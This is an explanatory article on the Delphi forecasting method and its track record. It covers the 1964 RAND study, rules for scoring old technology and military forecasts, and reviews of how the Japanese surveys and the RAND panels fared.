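# The track record of Delphi panels in forecasting technology and security

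## How a Delphi panel produces a forecast

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions separately and anonymously in two or more rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, developed the procedure in the 1950s and early 1960s. Gordon recalls in *The Delphi Method* (2016) that most of RAND's questions at the time concerned the military potential of future technology and possible political problems. Computers could not yet run useful quantitative models of these subjects. Governments, armed forces, companies and research institutes have since run thousands of Delphi panels. In a technology panel, each member usually gives the year by which they think an event has an even chance of having happened, and the panel's forecast is the median of those years.

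In one of the earliest Delphi exercises, in the early 1950s, seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest at the end. No war tested the estimates, so it is unknown whether they also became more accurate.

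RAND had also tried pooling the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, who learn within a day whether they were right. Forecasters who predict a date 30 years away get no such quick feedback, so the only way to learn how accurate these panels are is to score their old forecasts against what happened.

### The faults of committees

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three problems with face-to-face meetings of experts and pairs each with a feature of the Delphi procedure. First, dominant people sway the group, although how much a person talks has little to do with how much that person knows. Anonymous questionnaires weaken their influence. Second, much of the talk in a meeting serves the interests of individuals or the group rather than helping to solve the problem. Dalkey calls this noise, and the organisers of a Delphi reduce it by controlling what information passes between the experts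 from one round to the next. Third, groups press their members to conform. In a Delphi, nobody has to agree to a common position, because the organisers calculate the group's answer from all the experts' final answers, including those that differ from the majority.

Anonymity also makes it easier for panelists to change their minds. People dislike abandoning a stated opinion in front of colleagues, but on a private questionnaire they can do so without losing face.

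Even with anonymity, an expert who learns that most of the panel disagrees still feels some pull towards the majority. The RAND researchers Gordon and Helmer (1964) acknowledged this in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, where they write of a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, suspect that the pull is worst when the organisers send back only averages, without reasons.

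### From question to median

The organisers begin by choosing experts. Brown lists standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information and the expert's own estimate of competence as possible criteria, none of which is a record of accurate forecasts. Gordon advises drawing up a grid of candidates against the skills that the subject requires, and says panels usually have 15 to 35 people. Rowe and Wright recommend between five and 20, from different specialities. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, 2022) finds that the big technology surveys average about 2,000 participants, facing up to about 450 items. The results of a small panel, at least, represent only the people who took part. According to Gordon, they do not predict how a larger population, or even a different Delphi panel, would answer.

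The next step is to draw up the items, the separate events or quantities that the panel will judge. In the classical version, the experts suggest items in an open first questionnaire, and the organisers merge the replies into one structured list. Most organisers now write the list themselves. Either way, the wording matters a great deal. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only develop gradually.

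The experts then give their first estimates, which the organisers summarise with the panel median (the middle answer) and the quartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers). Suppose seven experts date an event to 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2045, 2060 and "never". The median is 2038 and the quartile range runs from 2032 to 2060. Both can be calculated despite the "never", but an average could not.

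Dalkey gives another reason for using the median. It is always at least as close to the true answer as half of the panel's answers are. This guarantee is weak because it compares the median only with the panel's own answers. If all seven experts are at least 20 years too early, the median is too.

*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes the later rounds. In the second round, the experts see the median and quartile range of the first-round answers and may revise their own. Anyone whose new answer falls outside the range has to give a reason. In the third round, the experts read a digest of those reasons and may revise again, and those still outside the range explain why the opposing arguments failed to persuade them. In the fourth round, the experts read these criticisms and may revise one last time. The median of the final answers becomes the panel's forecast.

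Helmer noticed that people without strong convictions tended to drift towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their estimates and defended them. That is roughly what the designers wanted. But only dissenters have to justify their estimates. Rowe and Wright therefore suggest collecting reasons from every panellist, partly because two people can give the same date for quite different reasons. Belton finds, however, that organisers of large surveys seldom ask for reasons.

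A Delphi panel has no set number of rounds. Organisers are supposed to stop when the answers stop changing, and Rowe and Wright consider three structured rounds generally enough. Some panellists also drop out with each extra round. Real-Time Delphi, a newer online form, has no fixed rounds, so each expert sees the current group answer and may revise their own at any time.

### One item in the 1964 study

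Gordon and Helmer's study made the method famous, and they published enough detail to follow a single item from start to finish. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 35 who worked at RAND and seven RAND consultants. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel filled one in.

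In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They reduced the replies to 49 items, including chemical control over heredity. In the second questionnaire, each expert assigned probabilities for that item to a series of periods, and the researchers calculated the year when the expert's cumulative probability reached 50%. They asked for that year directly in the third and fourth questionnaires.

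| Questionnaire | What the panel judged | Median | Quartile range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| 3 | Chemical control over hereditary defects, through molecular engineering | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| 4 | Feasibility, whether or not society accepts it, of chemical control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

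The range shrank by more than half, although nothing had happened to reveal the answer, which was still decades away. In the meantime, the experts had learned one another's opinions and read one argument. The fourth questionnaire included a minority view that control would come later than 2000 or never, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo and could not reach it until they learned to grow it outside the womb. Although this argument supported a later date, the late end of the range moved five years earlier in the answers that followed.

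The change of wording offers a simpler explanation. "Heredity" became "hereditary defects" and then "some hereditary defects", and the last version excluded the question of social acceptance. An expert could have changed their forecast a lot between questionnaires without changing any belief about biology. The panel's membership also changed, and with about 15 people answering, each end of the quartile range depends on the answers of three or four. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had contributed to the narrowing, and were even less certain what had moved the median.

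Three years later, Helmer was less careful when he illustrated the method with an item from the automation panel, a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. He reported that the median moved much earlier, to 1990, and that the range shrank considerably, "presumably influenced by convincing arguments". According to the 1964 report, the researchers first asked a vaguer question about machine intelligence on earth, then replaced it with the IQ test, and in the last questionnaire added a note on what "comprehend" meant. Between the final two questionnaires, the range went from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Arguments may have played a part, but the design gives no way to separate their effect from that of the changes to the question.

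This narrowing was typical. Across the items that four of the panels answered more than once, the median ratio of the final range to the original was about five-eighths. The range was also wider for events forecast further into the future. When the median forecast was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x* years ahead. A median of 2000, for example, went with quartiles of roughly 1988 and 2024. By that standard, the science panel ended in unusually close agreement about hereditary defects.

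The range describes how far the experts differ from one another. It is not a margin of error, because experts who share a wrong assumption can produce a narrow range around a date that is wrong by decades.

### Which panels have an outcome to score

Only some Delphi panels make forecasts. Gordon divides Delphi questions into whether and when something will happen, whether it should happen, and how people might bring it about or prevent it. A single panel may ask all three kinds. The 1964 war-prevention panel's median estimate of the probability of a major war within ten years was 10%, and anyone could check a decade later whether such a war had broken out. The same experts also rated the desirability of 42 proposals for making war less likely, from arms control to a standing United Nations police force, but no later event can show that a rating of "high" was correct.

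Linstone and Turoff (1975) write in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* that policy questions have no overall experts, "only advocates and referees". The organisers of a policy Delphi often want the widest possible spread of views, so they may not aim for agreement. Medical Delphi panels usually do aim for agreement, and doctors use them to write guidance where good evidence is scarce.

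*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024), for example, used a Delphi panel to develop a guideline for reporting Delphi studies. Of the 1,072 specialists invited, 91 completed the first round and 56 the third. An item went into the guideline if at least 75% of respondents gave it one of the top two marks on a seven-point scale, and 38 of the 65 proposed items passed. The panel achieved its aim, but this has no bearing on whether Delphi panels can predict anything. The same is true of most medical Delphi studies, so the number of published Delphi studies is poor evidence that the method forecasts accurately.

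Niederberger and colleagues note that some researchers have called even a single-round survey a Delphi, so the label needs checking. Without a second round, the experts cannot revise their answers, and the result is an ordinary expert survey.

### Scoring probabilities, and the rival methods

A forecast that gives a date can be checked by seeing whether the event happened by then. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that pass under a stated rule. A forecast that gives a probability needs a different measure, because a single outcome neither confirms nor refutes a 10% forecast.

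The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to an event that does not. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

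This version of the score runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original formula also counts the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which doubles every score on yes-or-no questions and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The two forecasts above score 0.13 on that scale. Researchers use both versions, so scores from different studies can be compared only after checking which version each study used.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events and about 70 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Checking this takes many forecasts, so the single 10% for a major war cannot show whether the war-prevention panel was well calibrated. Calibration is also not enough by itself. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but this does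 not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. The Brier score improves with calibration and also with probabilities that separate the wet days from the dry ones.

A rough version of the same test works for Delphi dates. If a panel's 50% years are well calibrated, about half of its events should have happened by their median dates. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they felt 90% confident that an event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, and about nine in ten events should have happened by then.

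A score is most useful when compared with another method's score on similar questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. In a prediction poll, forecasters whose past accuracy has been scored update their probabilities in an ongoing survey, and the organisers combine the probabilities statistically. A superforecaster is someone researchers have picked out for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

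Trend extrapolation continues a measured past trend and needs no panel. Gordon and Helmer thought it usually fairly reliable for five to ten years ahead, but expected to need expert intuition beyond that. They plotted an extrapolation of world population on the same chart as the panel's forecasts, and the panel's entire quartile range, out to 2050, lay below the extrapolated curve.

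## How to decide whether an old forecast came true

Anyone scoring an old forecast has to decide how early, late or incomplete an event can be and still count as fulfilling it. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same forecast can pass under one team's rules and fail under another's.

### The rules and what they reward

The most lenient rules ignore the forecast date. In a realisation assessment, experts judge only whether a technology exists, fully or in part, at the time of the assessment. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how expert panels sorted the topics from Japan's first five national Delphi surveys into fully realised, partially realised and not realised around the end of 2009. The panels did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to determine the year in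 which a technology arrived.

Under this rule, a technology forecast for 1980 that arrived in 2005 counts as much as one that arrived on time. Topics in older surveys have also had longer to come true, and Yokoo finds that the share of fully realised topics rises with time. An old survey can therefore score higher than a recent one even if its panel was no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) used an even looser rule that also counted predictions "in the process of fulfilment".

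Under a stricter rule, the event must have happened by the forecast year. A panel's median date is the year by which it gives the event an even chance of having happened, so the ideal hit rate is 50%, and a rate of 90% means the panel dated most events too late. Treating a higher hit rate as better therefore rewards panels for naming distant years. The rule also counts an event that happens decades early as a hit, even though the forecast would have misled anyone who relied on the date.

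Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, penalise early arrivals as well as late ones. They accept an event only if it happens within a window around the forecast year, extending 30% of the horizon in each direction. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a follow-up by a member of the same team, uses the same rule:

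$$|\text{actual year} - \text{forecast year}| \le 0.3 \times (\text{forecast year} - \text{year the forecast was made})$$

The allowed error is 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passes if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. An eight-year error is acceptable for a 30-year forecast, but a two-year error is too large for a five-year one. Scaling the margin this way seems fair if uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon, as it roughly did among the RAND experts in 1964. But there is no special reason to choose 30%, and Mullins calls the figure subjective.

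Mullins also records how many years early or late each event came. If one event comes ten years early and another ten years late, the errors average to zero unless the researcher ignores the direction of each error. The average also leaves out the worst failures, because an event that has never happened has no error in years.

The choice of rule can determine which forecasting method looks best, since Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Organisers can separate these questions by asking panellists both. A 1987 Delphi on cognitive rehabilitation therapy asked 50 professionals how likely 31 developments were and when they would probably occur. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) later checked their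 answers.

Military technology needs a different threshold, because an army may not buy a weapon until it expects to use it. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, therefore used technology readiness levels, the US Department of Defense's scale for how mature a technology is. They required level 8, at which engineers have built an actual system and qualified it through tests, rather than level 9, which also requires successful missions. They also accepted a system that was on sale or in experimental use, in any technologically developed country. This threshold rewards forecasters for knowing what engineers will be able to build. It is less useful to a planner who wants to know what an enemy will have in service, because a forecast can count as correct even if no army ever orders the system.

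Kott and Perconti also allowed partial credit. Their assessors could give 0 for "not true at all", 0.5 for "half true", 1 for "entirely true", or a mark in between. A zero would be harsh, for example, if a forecaster said that a machine would perform two functions and it performs only one because nobody wants the other any more. In practice, most marks were 0 or 1.

Assessors can easily give partial credit too generously when a topic is broad, because almost any progress could count as partial realisation. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 Japanese survey as having come true more than five years early, but the assessors had marked all 13 only "partially realised". One was artificial intelligence that mimics the thought process in the brain, which the panel had forecast for 2017. Another was an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion.

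### Four Japanese topics, three verdicts

The table applies three of the rules to four topics that Yokoo discusses. ISDN, the Integrated Services Digital Network, was a standard for carrying voice and data digitally over telephone lines.

| Topic | Survey | Forecast year | 30% window | What happened | Exists when assessed | By forecast year | Within window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV vaccine | 1992 | 2003 | 1999.7–2006.3 | Unrealised at end of 2009 | Miss | Miss | Miss |
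| Cloning livestock from body cells | 1997 | 2015 | 2009.6–2020.4 | Dolly the sheep, announced February 1997 | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| ISDN network covering almost every country | 1992 | 2004 | 2000.4–2007.6 | Another technology took over | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Worldwide booking network for transport and large hotels | 1971 | 1980 | 1977.3–1982.7 | Realised, year not recorded | Hit | Unknown | Unknown |

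Two of the four forecasts count as correct if the technology only has to exist, one or two if it has to exist by the forecast year, and at most one under the window rule. This shows how much a hit rate can depend on the scorer's choices, but four hand-picked topics can't measure the accuracy of the Japanese surveys.

The HIV vaccine forecast is the only simple case, because it was wrong under every rule. The assessors attributed the failure to technical difficulty.

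The experts answered the cloning question just before the announcement of Dolly. They were looking 18 years ahead, so the window is 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 years either way. Dolly came 18 years early, so the forecast misses the window. Under the by-the-date rule it is a success, which is absurd if the survey was meant to warn people what was coming. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide the views of a far-sighted minority.

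The 1971 survey had a similar topic, a technique for producing genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells, which it forecast for 2000. Dolly the sheep came three years early, well within the allowed window of 8.7 years either way. If a sheep counts as a laboratory animal, the 1971 forecast passes, while the 1997 forecast fails. A strict assessor might also object that one sheep is not yet a cloning technology, which could change both verdicts under a readiness threshold.

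The ISDN topic failed because its wording tied the forecast to a particular standard. An earlier panel had forecast much the same service in 1982, an international data network that would cover almost every country and connect to Japan's own, and Yokoo includes that topic among the realised examples. Kott and Perconti warn that a technology forecast may refer to a component, a complete system or a capability that users will have. An assessor who cared about the capability could reasonably give the ISDN topic half a point.

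The realisation assessment lists the booking network as a hit, but without a year. Yokoo writes that the internet now provides such services, which would make the forecast many years late. If an earlier network limited to airlines and large hotels counts, the forecast may have been on time. To apply either of the stricter rules, someone would first have to choose a definition and search the historical record.

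### Why old forecasts teach so little

Problems like these run through the whole literature. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. It found little to learn from past exercises, even after the foundation had commissioned Mullins's study for the purpose.

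Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the internet met this description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. One remedy is to name judges in advance and have forecasters predict their verdict, as the forecasting site Metaculus did for a question about a disputed nuclear technology. Muehlhauser thinks this is often too expensive.

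Scorers have to decide for themselves how to treat hedged forecasts, and their methods differ. Mullins discarded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen. Kott and Perconti kept forecasts that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, but rewrote them as assertions that it would be available, so a cautious forecast could be scored as a failure.

Scoring a forecast as the wrong type can also give odd results. Mullins treats nearly every item as a forecast of when something will first happen. In the notes to the Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser points to a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast was scored as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the window allowed an error of only 3.6 years.

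Even a precise forecast can't be checked if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources Mullins found counted people aged 15 and over, and the two sources disagreed substantially. Of 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, Mullins could check only 435. The other 43% are probably not a random sample, because a population figure is easier to check than the spread of a technology that no agency tracks.

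Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters rarely state how confident they are, so nobody can check their calibration. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute for numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The person who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy apparently thought it meant better odds than that.

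This criticism often doesn't apply to Delphi panels, because the experts name the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. Scorers tend to ignore this probability. Mullins's rules exclude forecasts with a probability between 40% and 60%, which would rule out these dates, yet the study includes dozens of items from the 1964 RAND panels. Some of these items give spans such as 1972 to 1988, which look like quartile ranges. Mullins counts any stated range as the window for success, so a panel that agrees closely has a narrower window in which to be right.

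Without a baseline, nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Including many such items can raise a large survey's hit rate. Few old studies include a fair comparison, which would test the panel against a simple method applied to the same items, such as polling educated non-experts or extending the past trend.

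Mullins calculated the success rate of random guessing, assuming that an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years and that guesses have horizons of one to 36 years, averaging 18.5. If the window extends 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year, its average width is 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 18.5 = 12.1 years, counting the forecast year itself. Dividing this by 59 gives a success rate of about 21%. The rate would be 8% if the window extended 10% of the horizon on either side, and 60% if it extended 100%.

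Muehlhauser does not find this 21% baseline convincing. Many of the items, such as a prediction that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000, do not forecast when something will first happen. The 59-year range is also somewhat arbitrary, because it is the longest horizon that Mullins kept plus the largest error. If the events could fall anywhere in a century, the same guesser would score only 12%. People also do not guess at random, so even a panel that clearly beats 21% may know no more than an ordinary newspaper reader.

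Muehlhauser also points out that most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Japan is a partial exception, as its organisers have reviewed earlier surveys since 1992. He adds that researchers did not randomly assign questions to different methods. For example, nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts come from the 1964 RAND report, so readers cannot use the study to separate the accuracy of experts in general from that of one project.

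The scorers may also have an interest in the result. The futurist Andy Hines reports that his and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to rate 100 forecasts that other people had published in 1967, and the panel judged fewer than half "good and timely". These were different forecasts, so the gap does not prove that anyone marked generously, but self-assessed scores still warrant some skepticism.

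Outside experts also have to use their judgement. Kott and Perconti's ten assessors were all civilian employees of the US Army. Six rated a forecast about tilt-rotor combat aircraft half true, and another rated it not true at all. Forecasters can leave less to the scorer by fixing the terms in advance. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks attaches labels such as "no earlier than" and "by" to technology forecasts made in January 2018. This settled the acceptable dates before the outcomes were known, though Brooks still scores the forecasts.

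A survey of 1,000 topics may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent tests, because long-range forecasts on many subjects can go wrong for the same reason. The research organisation Rethink Priorities notes this problem and gives the example of predictions from 2015 that the COVID-19 pandemic upset.

Finally, a forecast can change its own outcome. If a ministry reads that a technology is ten years away and funds it heavily, the technology may arrive on time because of the forecast. If a panel forecasts a war and governments act to prevent it, the forecast may look wrong because the warning prevented the war. To tell these cases from ordinary hits and misses, a scorer would need to know what would have happened without the forecast, but can see only what did happen.

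### Whether accuracy is the right test

Some practitioners object to judging forecasts by whether they came true. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, even if it is inaccurate. Kott and Perconti report a related suggestion by Rowe and Wright that the consensus that experts reach while forecasting may be more valuable than the forecast. Belton suspects that the organisers of large national surveys also have other aims, such as showing that many experts took part.

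The argument is sound when people use a panel to consider a wider range of possibilities. Yokoo explains that the Japanese surveys sometimes include incompatible technologies as alternatives, as well as ambitious topics meant to explore where research might go. Some of these are bound to fail, and a perfect score would suggest that the organisers had asked only safe questions. Such a survey can still help a research agency by alerting it to a neglected field, even if the forecast date is wrong.

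A good discussion does not make up for a wrong forecast once someone relies on the date or the probability. An army that expects a new weapon in 20 years may delay its defences and be unprepared if the weapon comes in ten. Kott and Perconti go further and say that an inaccurate, potentially misleading forecast is worse than none. Consensus does not remove this risk, since experts can agree on the wrong year. Organisers also cannot fully control how readers use the results. Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, recalls that clients sometimes ask futurists for their single most probable forecast.

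Judging forecasts by the decisions they lead to is also harder than checking dates, because it requires comparing those decisions with ones that nobody made. The National Research Council committee accepts that only hindsight can show whether a decision was good. Anyone who defends a panel as useful should therefore be able to name decisions that it improved. Yokoo defends the Japanese surveys as useful, but also cites the share of topics that came true as evidence of their reliability.

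## The 1964 RAND forecasts and what happened

Most of the dates in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study have passed, so its forecasts can be checked. But the study was a weak test of expert opinion in general, because 42 of its 82 respondents worked for RAND or advised it.

Participation in the six panels also varied between rounds, around an average of 14.5 replies per questionnaire. The population panel got 12, 7, 10 and 13 replies in its four rounds. In each panel, between 36% and 53% of participants answered only one questionnaire, so they never revised an estimate after seeing what the others thought. The weapons panel kept 40% of its participants through all four rounds, but no other panel kept much more than a fifth.

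The 82 panellists included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and 12 economists. Only one was a military officer, although two of the panels dealt with war and weapons. Gordon and Helmer's breakdown has no category for biologists or doctors, yet the science panel forecast organ transplants, general immunisation and control of ageing. Five panellists were writers, including the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

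### Sixteen dated forecasts

Gordon and Helmer show most of their dates only as bars on charts. The table below lists the 16 forecasts for which they also print a quartile range and a median of 2000 or earlier, all from the science, automation and space panels. These are not a random sample, because Gordon and Helmer printed such figures mainly for developments that might affect future weapons, and added a few to illustrate the method.

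The verdicts use the 30% window, with the horizon counted from 1964. "Late" means the event came after this window or has still not happened.

| Forecast | Median | Quartile range | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | Soviet Union successfully tested an interceptor in 1968 | Late |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 | On time |
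| Crewed inspection of satellites | 1970 | 1970–1974 | Gemini 10 astronauts visited an abandoned target vehicle in 1966 | Early |
| Simple, inexpensive contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | US regulators approved the pill in 1960 | Early |
| Ultra-light synthetic materials | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Carbon fibre and Kevlar came into commercial use around 1971 | On time |
| Tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | US control centres had computerised tracking by the mid-1970s, but not of every aircraft | Unclear |
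| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Gradual improvement | Unclear |
| Automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Common in parts of industry, not in national planning | Unclear |
| Widely accepted personality-changing drugs | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Tranquillisers and antidepressants became common, but as medical treatments | Unclear |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial plant | Late |
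| Regional weather control | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Cloud seeding has only modest effects | Late |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | AI models reached this kind of ability in the 2020s | Late |
| Propellants and raw materials made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not done | Late |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Vaccines still target particular diseases | Late |
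| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors reported a successful gene therapy in 2000 | On time |
| Global ballistic transport | 2000 | 1985–never | Not available | Late |

Of the 16 forecasts, four are too vague to judge. Of the other 12, three events happened when predicted, two came early, and seven came late or not at all. That 25% success rate is close to the 21% that Mullins calculated for random guessing, but 12 forecasts are far too few to separate skill from luck.

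The near-term forecasts were better than this count suggests. The satellite interceptor forecast counts as a miss because the rule allows an error of only 0.9 years on a three-year forecast, and the test came one year late. The contraceptive pill was already on sale when the panel met, so the experts were probably thinking of something cheaper or more widely used. Apart from the pill, every event expected by 1971 happened within four years of its median date, but only one of the seven events expected in 1986 or later happened on time.

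The panels were also overconfident. If their median dates had been well calibrated, about six of the 12 events should have happened by those dates, but only four had. The 90% dates, by which the panels thought an event 90% likely to have happened, were typically 1.8 times as far from 1964 as the medians. That puts them at about 2004 for fusion power, 2011 for weather control and 2018 for general immunisation. By this estimate, the 90% dates for ten of the 12 events have passed, and about nine of those ten events should have happened in time, but only five did.

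The space panel forecast the first Moon landing well, but not what came after it. Its chart, which lists events by median date, places a crewed lunar landing between 1968 and 1970, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969. The panel also expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, but no one has yet stayed on the Moon for much more than three days. Gordon and Helmer thought the experts agreed so closely about the next 15 years because they were following a firm timetable. No such timetable existed for what would follow the first landings, and NASA cancelled the last planned Apollo missions in 1970. Engineers could judge whether a base was feasible but had no special knowledge of whether politicians would pay for one.

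The forecast of automatic translation by 1984 is harder to score, because it was right for a few specialised users but too early for everyone else. Gordon and Helmer's picture of the world in 1984 includes translating machines that improve worldwide communication. The US Air Force had used a machine to translate Russian since about 1970, and a Canadian system began translating weather bulletins in 1977. Neither did much for the general public, who got free online translation only in the late 1990s. The automation panel had a separate item for machine translation with correct grammar, which arrived later still.

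### Kinder reviews

In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon looks back at the study and lists 13 forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses. The misses were fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, a world population below six billion in 2000 and a crewed landing on Mars. Gordon gives no dates or scoring rule and describes the review as cursory, so the implied success rate of 72% may not be reliable.

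The choice of items also makes the record look better. All 13 successes are among the first 19 of the 31 items on the science panel's chart, which is ordered by median date. The last 12 include drugs that raise intelligence, a 50-year extension of the human lifespan, control of gravity and the use of telepathy. Most of these had dates too distant to count as failures yet, but leaving them out makes the panel look more sober than it was.

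Gordon also mentions a 1970 review by Robert Ament, who compared the 1964 forecasts with those of a similar study from 1969. The review came too early to be much of a test of accuracy, because only four of the 16 median dates in the table had arrived by the end of 1970. The comparison mostly shows how expert opinion had changed in five years.

In RAND's own short retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) writes that many predictions came true and gives artificial organs, oral contraceptives and language translators as examples. The article is a collection of anecdotes, with no sample or count. It also attributes the prediction of gravity control to one panellist, but the science panel's median date for it was around the middle of this century. At least a quarter of the panel's answers were "never".

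Helmer, one of the study's directors, later presented his own forecasts, which were more confident than the panels' answers and less accurate. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) told a conference in Tokyo that a permanent Moon colony and the near-disappearance of cash were "virtually certain" by 2000. He called competitive fusion power, regional weather control and immunisation against all bacterial and viral diseases very probable. The science panel's median date for general immunisation was 1994, so the typical expert thought the chance of having it by 2000 was only somewhat better than even.

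### Weapons and secrecy

The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and rated each for feasibility and effectiveness. Gordon and Helmer dropped 26 because a majority thought them very unlikely to be feasible in the foreseeable future, not effective enough to matter, or both. The remaining 32 ranged from small nuclear weapons for ground troops to mind reading. Checking these 32 can show which promising weapons were never developed, but not how often the majority rejected an idea that later worked.

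Secrecy affected the answers because experts who knew about classified projects had to be careful about what they wrote, while those without access did not know what already existed. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified study would have produced more items and more reliable dates. One item, for example, was an orbiting reconnaissance station. The United States had been secretly photographing the Soviet Union from uncrewed satellites since 1960, but nobody who knew this could say so on an open questionnaire.

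Trained dolphins may be another example. The panel ranked their use in detecting submarines 30th of 32 items by expected date. Bauman points out that in 1964 militaries were already training marine mammals to find mines. Detecting submarines is a different job, but the idea was much less remote than its rank suggests.

The dates also depended on political decisions. The panel first estimated when each weapon would be ready under existing policy and under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. In the last round, the experts had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme. They agreed less on these dates, and the typical quartile range was about 40% wider than for the estimates under existing policy. In a few cases the new median was later than both earlier ones. Gordon and Helmer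 suspected that the experts had previously assumed that someone would decide to build the weapon, and were now allowing for the possibility that nobody would.

The medians and quartiles for weapons appear only on a chart, so the next table uses the deadlines in Gordon and Helmer's written descriptions of 1984 and 2000.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated battlefield systems | 1984 | Armies had battlefield computers and live video from drones, but South Korea tested robot sentry guns only around 2010 | Half right |
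| Various directed-energy weapons | 1984 | British ships carried laser dazzlers in 1982; the US Navy deployed a laser that could destroy small targets in 2014 | Mostly wrong |
| "Quite effective" ground-launched defence against intercontinental missiles | 1984 | The only US site closed in 1976 | Wrong |
| Effective missile defence by air-launched interceptors and energy beams | 2000 | Neither entered service | Wrong |

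The panel's definition of battlefield automation included computers, robot sentries and television surveillance. Two of the three existed by 1984, so the forecast gets half a mark. Judged on robot sentries alone, it missed by about 25 years.

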